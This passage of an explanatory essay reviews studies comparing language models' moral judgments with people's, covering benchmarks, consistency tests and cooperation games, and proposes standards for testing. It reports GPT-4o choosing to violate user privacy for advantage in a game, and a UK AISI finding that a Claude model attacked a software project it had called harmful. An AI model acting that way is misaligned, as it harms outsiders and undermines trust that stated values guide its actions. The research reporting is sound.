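Agreement with people is still worth measuring, though it doesn't measure moral truth. The result depends heavily on the statistic used. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes an earlier comparison in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models' predictions also correlated highly with the average ratings of 940 people, but differed clearly from those averages in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse.

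Both findings can be true because correlation ignores scale. If people rate three actions at −2, 0 and +2, and a machine rates them at −4, 0 and +4, the correlation is 1. But a designer who used the machine's ratings as a reward would give every moral consideration twice the intended weight relative to the passenger's time.

A difference between a model's moral judgments and people's can also be an improvement. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* tested various models on the Moral Machine's crash dilemmas and measured how much each feature of a person raised the chance that a model would spare them. Being young rather than old raised it by about 50 percentage points in people's answers, but by only about 20 in those of most GPT-4o models. The models were further from public opinion but closer to the German rules, which forbid distinctions by age. But nearly all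 of them also favoured pedestrians over passengers by more than 50 points, compared with 10 for people, and whether that is an improvement is much less clear.

*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 models with both lay people and moral theories. It used the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a psychological questionnaire with nine statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five statements concern impartial beneficence, the view that people should do the most good for everyone, even when that requires personal sacrifice. The other four concern instrumental harm, or harming some people for a greater good. A strict utilitarian would agree with both kinds of statement.

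Models' answers vary with the wording of a question and the order of the options, so the researchers wrote six versions of the instructions, some with the scale reversed. They put each statement to each model ten times per version and averaged the answers. The table shows some of the results alongside those of 282 lay people from an earlier study.

| Respondent | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
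|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 5.82 | 1.65 |
| Gemma 1.1 (7B) | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| Yi (6B) | 5.37 | 3.72 |

Four models contradicted themselves so often about instrumental harm that Marraffini and colleagues discarded their scores. Of the other 11, nine accepted such harm significantly less than lay people did. Most models also endorsed impartial beneficence significantly more than lay people did, although the larger models were closer to them. The researchers compared this combination with the answers of philosophers who hold established moral theories, and concluded that it matches none of those theories. The pattern was similar for 90 more statements, which GPT-4 drafted and three experts on utilitarianism checked.

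These differences are less alarming than they look. Lay people disagree a lot, and GPT-4's score for instrumental harm is about one standard deviation below their average, so many people would give similar answers. Unusual reluctance to sacrifice innocent people is also not obviously a defect in a machine. Most of the lay people had been to college and answered in English, though a study of 15,420 people in Latin America found similar averages.

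### Whether the answers fit together

We can test whether a machine's moral advice is consistent without deciding whose morality is correct. GPT-4o recommended diverting the trolley in 41.5% of its answers, advised against it in 30.7%, and evaded the question or refused to reply in the other 27.8%. At those rates, two users who asked the same question would get opposite advice about a quarter of the time. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* calls consistency an uncontroversial ethical requirement, but notes that people often fail to meet it.

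Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested whether models were consistent when they reasoned within a single ethical theory. They chose three fairly small models, from OpenAI, Mistral and Meta, and had each one answer from the standpoint of deontology, utilitarianism or virtue ethics. The scenarios involved conflicts such as truthfulness against good consequences, or fairness against efficiency. Each test had three steps:

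1. The model answered three questions about one scenario, which framed the same situation in slightly different ways.
2. AI agents and human annotators translated each answer into logical statements about what is obligatory, permissible or forbidden.
3. The researchers compared the three answers in pairs and counted the pairs that contradicted each other.

The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost none to 78%, depending on the theory and the scenario. A model has not learned deontology if it calls the same lie forbidden in one answer and permissible in the next, even if it explains both answers fluently.

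However, some of the contradictions may not reflect poor moral judgment. The questions raised slightly different moral tensions, so a good judge might reasonably answer them differently. Translating prose into logic can also turn "usually" into "always", which then conflicts with an exception mentioned elsewhere. Each scenario supplies only three pairs, and larger models may do better. Consistency also isn't enough, because a car that passed every cyclist too closely would be consistent.

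### What models say and what they do

Everything so far concerns machines' statements. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) tested how nine language models acted when the moral option lowered their payoff. The models repeatedly played either the prisoner's dilemma or a game in which each player decides how much to pay into a shared fund. In the moral versions, a story made cooperation the ethical choice.

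In one story, the model runs a company that competes with a rival to sell a language model. Each month it can train on data that respects users' privacy or data that violates it. If there are 100 new users a month and both companies respect privacy, each gets 50. If only one violates it, the violator gets 75 and the other gets 25. If both do, a scandal leaves them with 30 each. Violating privacy brings in more users that month whatever the rival does. In a published excerpt, GPT-4o writes that a violation could give it a strategic advantage and chooses it.

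In the other stories, business partners had signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully, or competing manufacturers could save money by harming the environment. The researchers varied whether the opponent always cooperated or always defected, and whether low earnings could end the game early. The table gives the average level of cooperation for six of the models, with and without a moral story.

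| Model | No moral story | Moral story |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

All nine models cooperated more when the game had a moral story, but none cooperated consistently. They all cooperated less when they risked elimination. Most behaved best towards a business partner and worst in the privacy story, where the people harmed were outsiders.

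A score of 100% may not be the right target, because half of the opponents always defected, and many people would think it fair to stop honouring a contract that the other side keeps breaking. The experiment also had no human comparison group, and a manager under the same pressure might do better than GPT-4o mini or worse than Qwen. The researchers did not ask the models whether violating privacy was wrong, so the experiment measures the models' conduct but not how far it departs from their own judgements.

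In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, when asked separately, often said an attack on a software project would be harmful. But telling the model that the target was a real person did not make it attack less often.

Gogoshin observed that people usually know what they should do but fail to do it, and doubted that machines are especially prone to this. The Institute's finding shows that at least one capable model can fail in much the same way. A high score on a test of moral judgement is therefore weak evidence of how a model will act when it has a task to finish.

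### What a usable standard would need

The comparative test is a reasonable starting point because it lets a machine do better than people. The person in the comparison should be competent at the job, as in the British standard for driverless cars. The judges should include people who know the job well, and no judge should know which decisions are the machine's.

The test cases should be unfamiliar to the machine. Delphi did well on examples from the collections it had trained on but badly when the public could type anything. An and Du's test scenarios also came from the same collection as their training scenarios. Meincke and colleagues' use of newly published dilemmas is a better model. Examiners also need many more cases than most of these studies used. If a machine gets ten out of ten independent cases right, its true error rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% level of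 confidence. To show that it makes a dangerous mistake less than once in 1,000 cases, examiners would need about 3,000 cases without such a mistake.

Judges should also say how bad each mistake is. Recall the invented machine that corrected 45 of people's needless waits behind cyclists but added five dangerous passes. It was right in 94% of cases and people were right in 90%. If one dangerous pass is as bad as w needless waits, the machine is better than people only when

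5w < 45

which means that w must be less than 9. Few people would accept nine short delays as the equivalent of endangering a cyclist, so this machine should fail despite its higher accuracy. Even a good total shouldn't excuse a serious kind of mistake that a competent person would almost never make.

Examiners can test consistency with the philosophers' method of changing one detail at a time. Removing the double yellow lines from a narrow road should not change whether a self-driving car waits behind a cyclist, but making the road wide and empty should. With a language model, examiners can reword the question or reverse the meanings of "yes" and "no" and check that its judgment stays the same.

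Finally, examiners have to watch what the machine does when behaving well conflicts with its objective. An interview can't replace this, and neither can a test-track demonstration if the machine behaves differently elsewhere. For a car trained to save time, examiners would have to observe how it drives behind cyclists when it is running late, including on roads without speed cameras.
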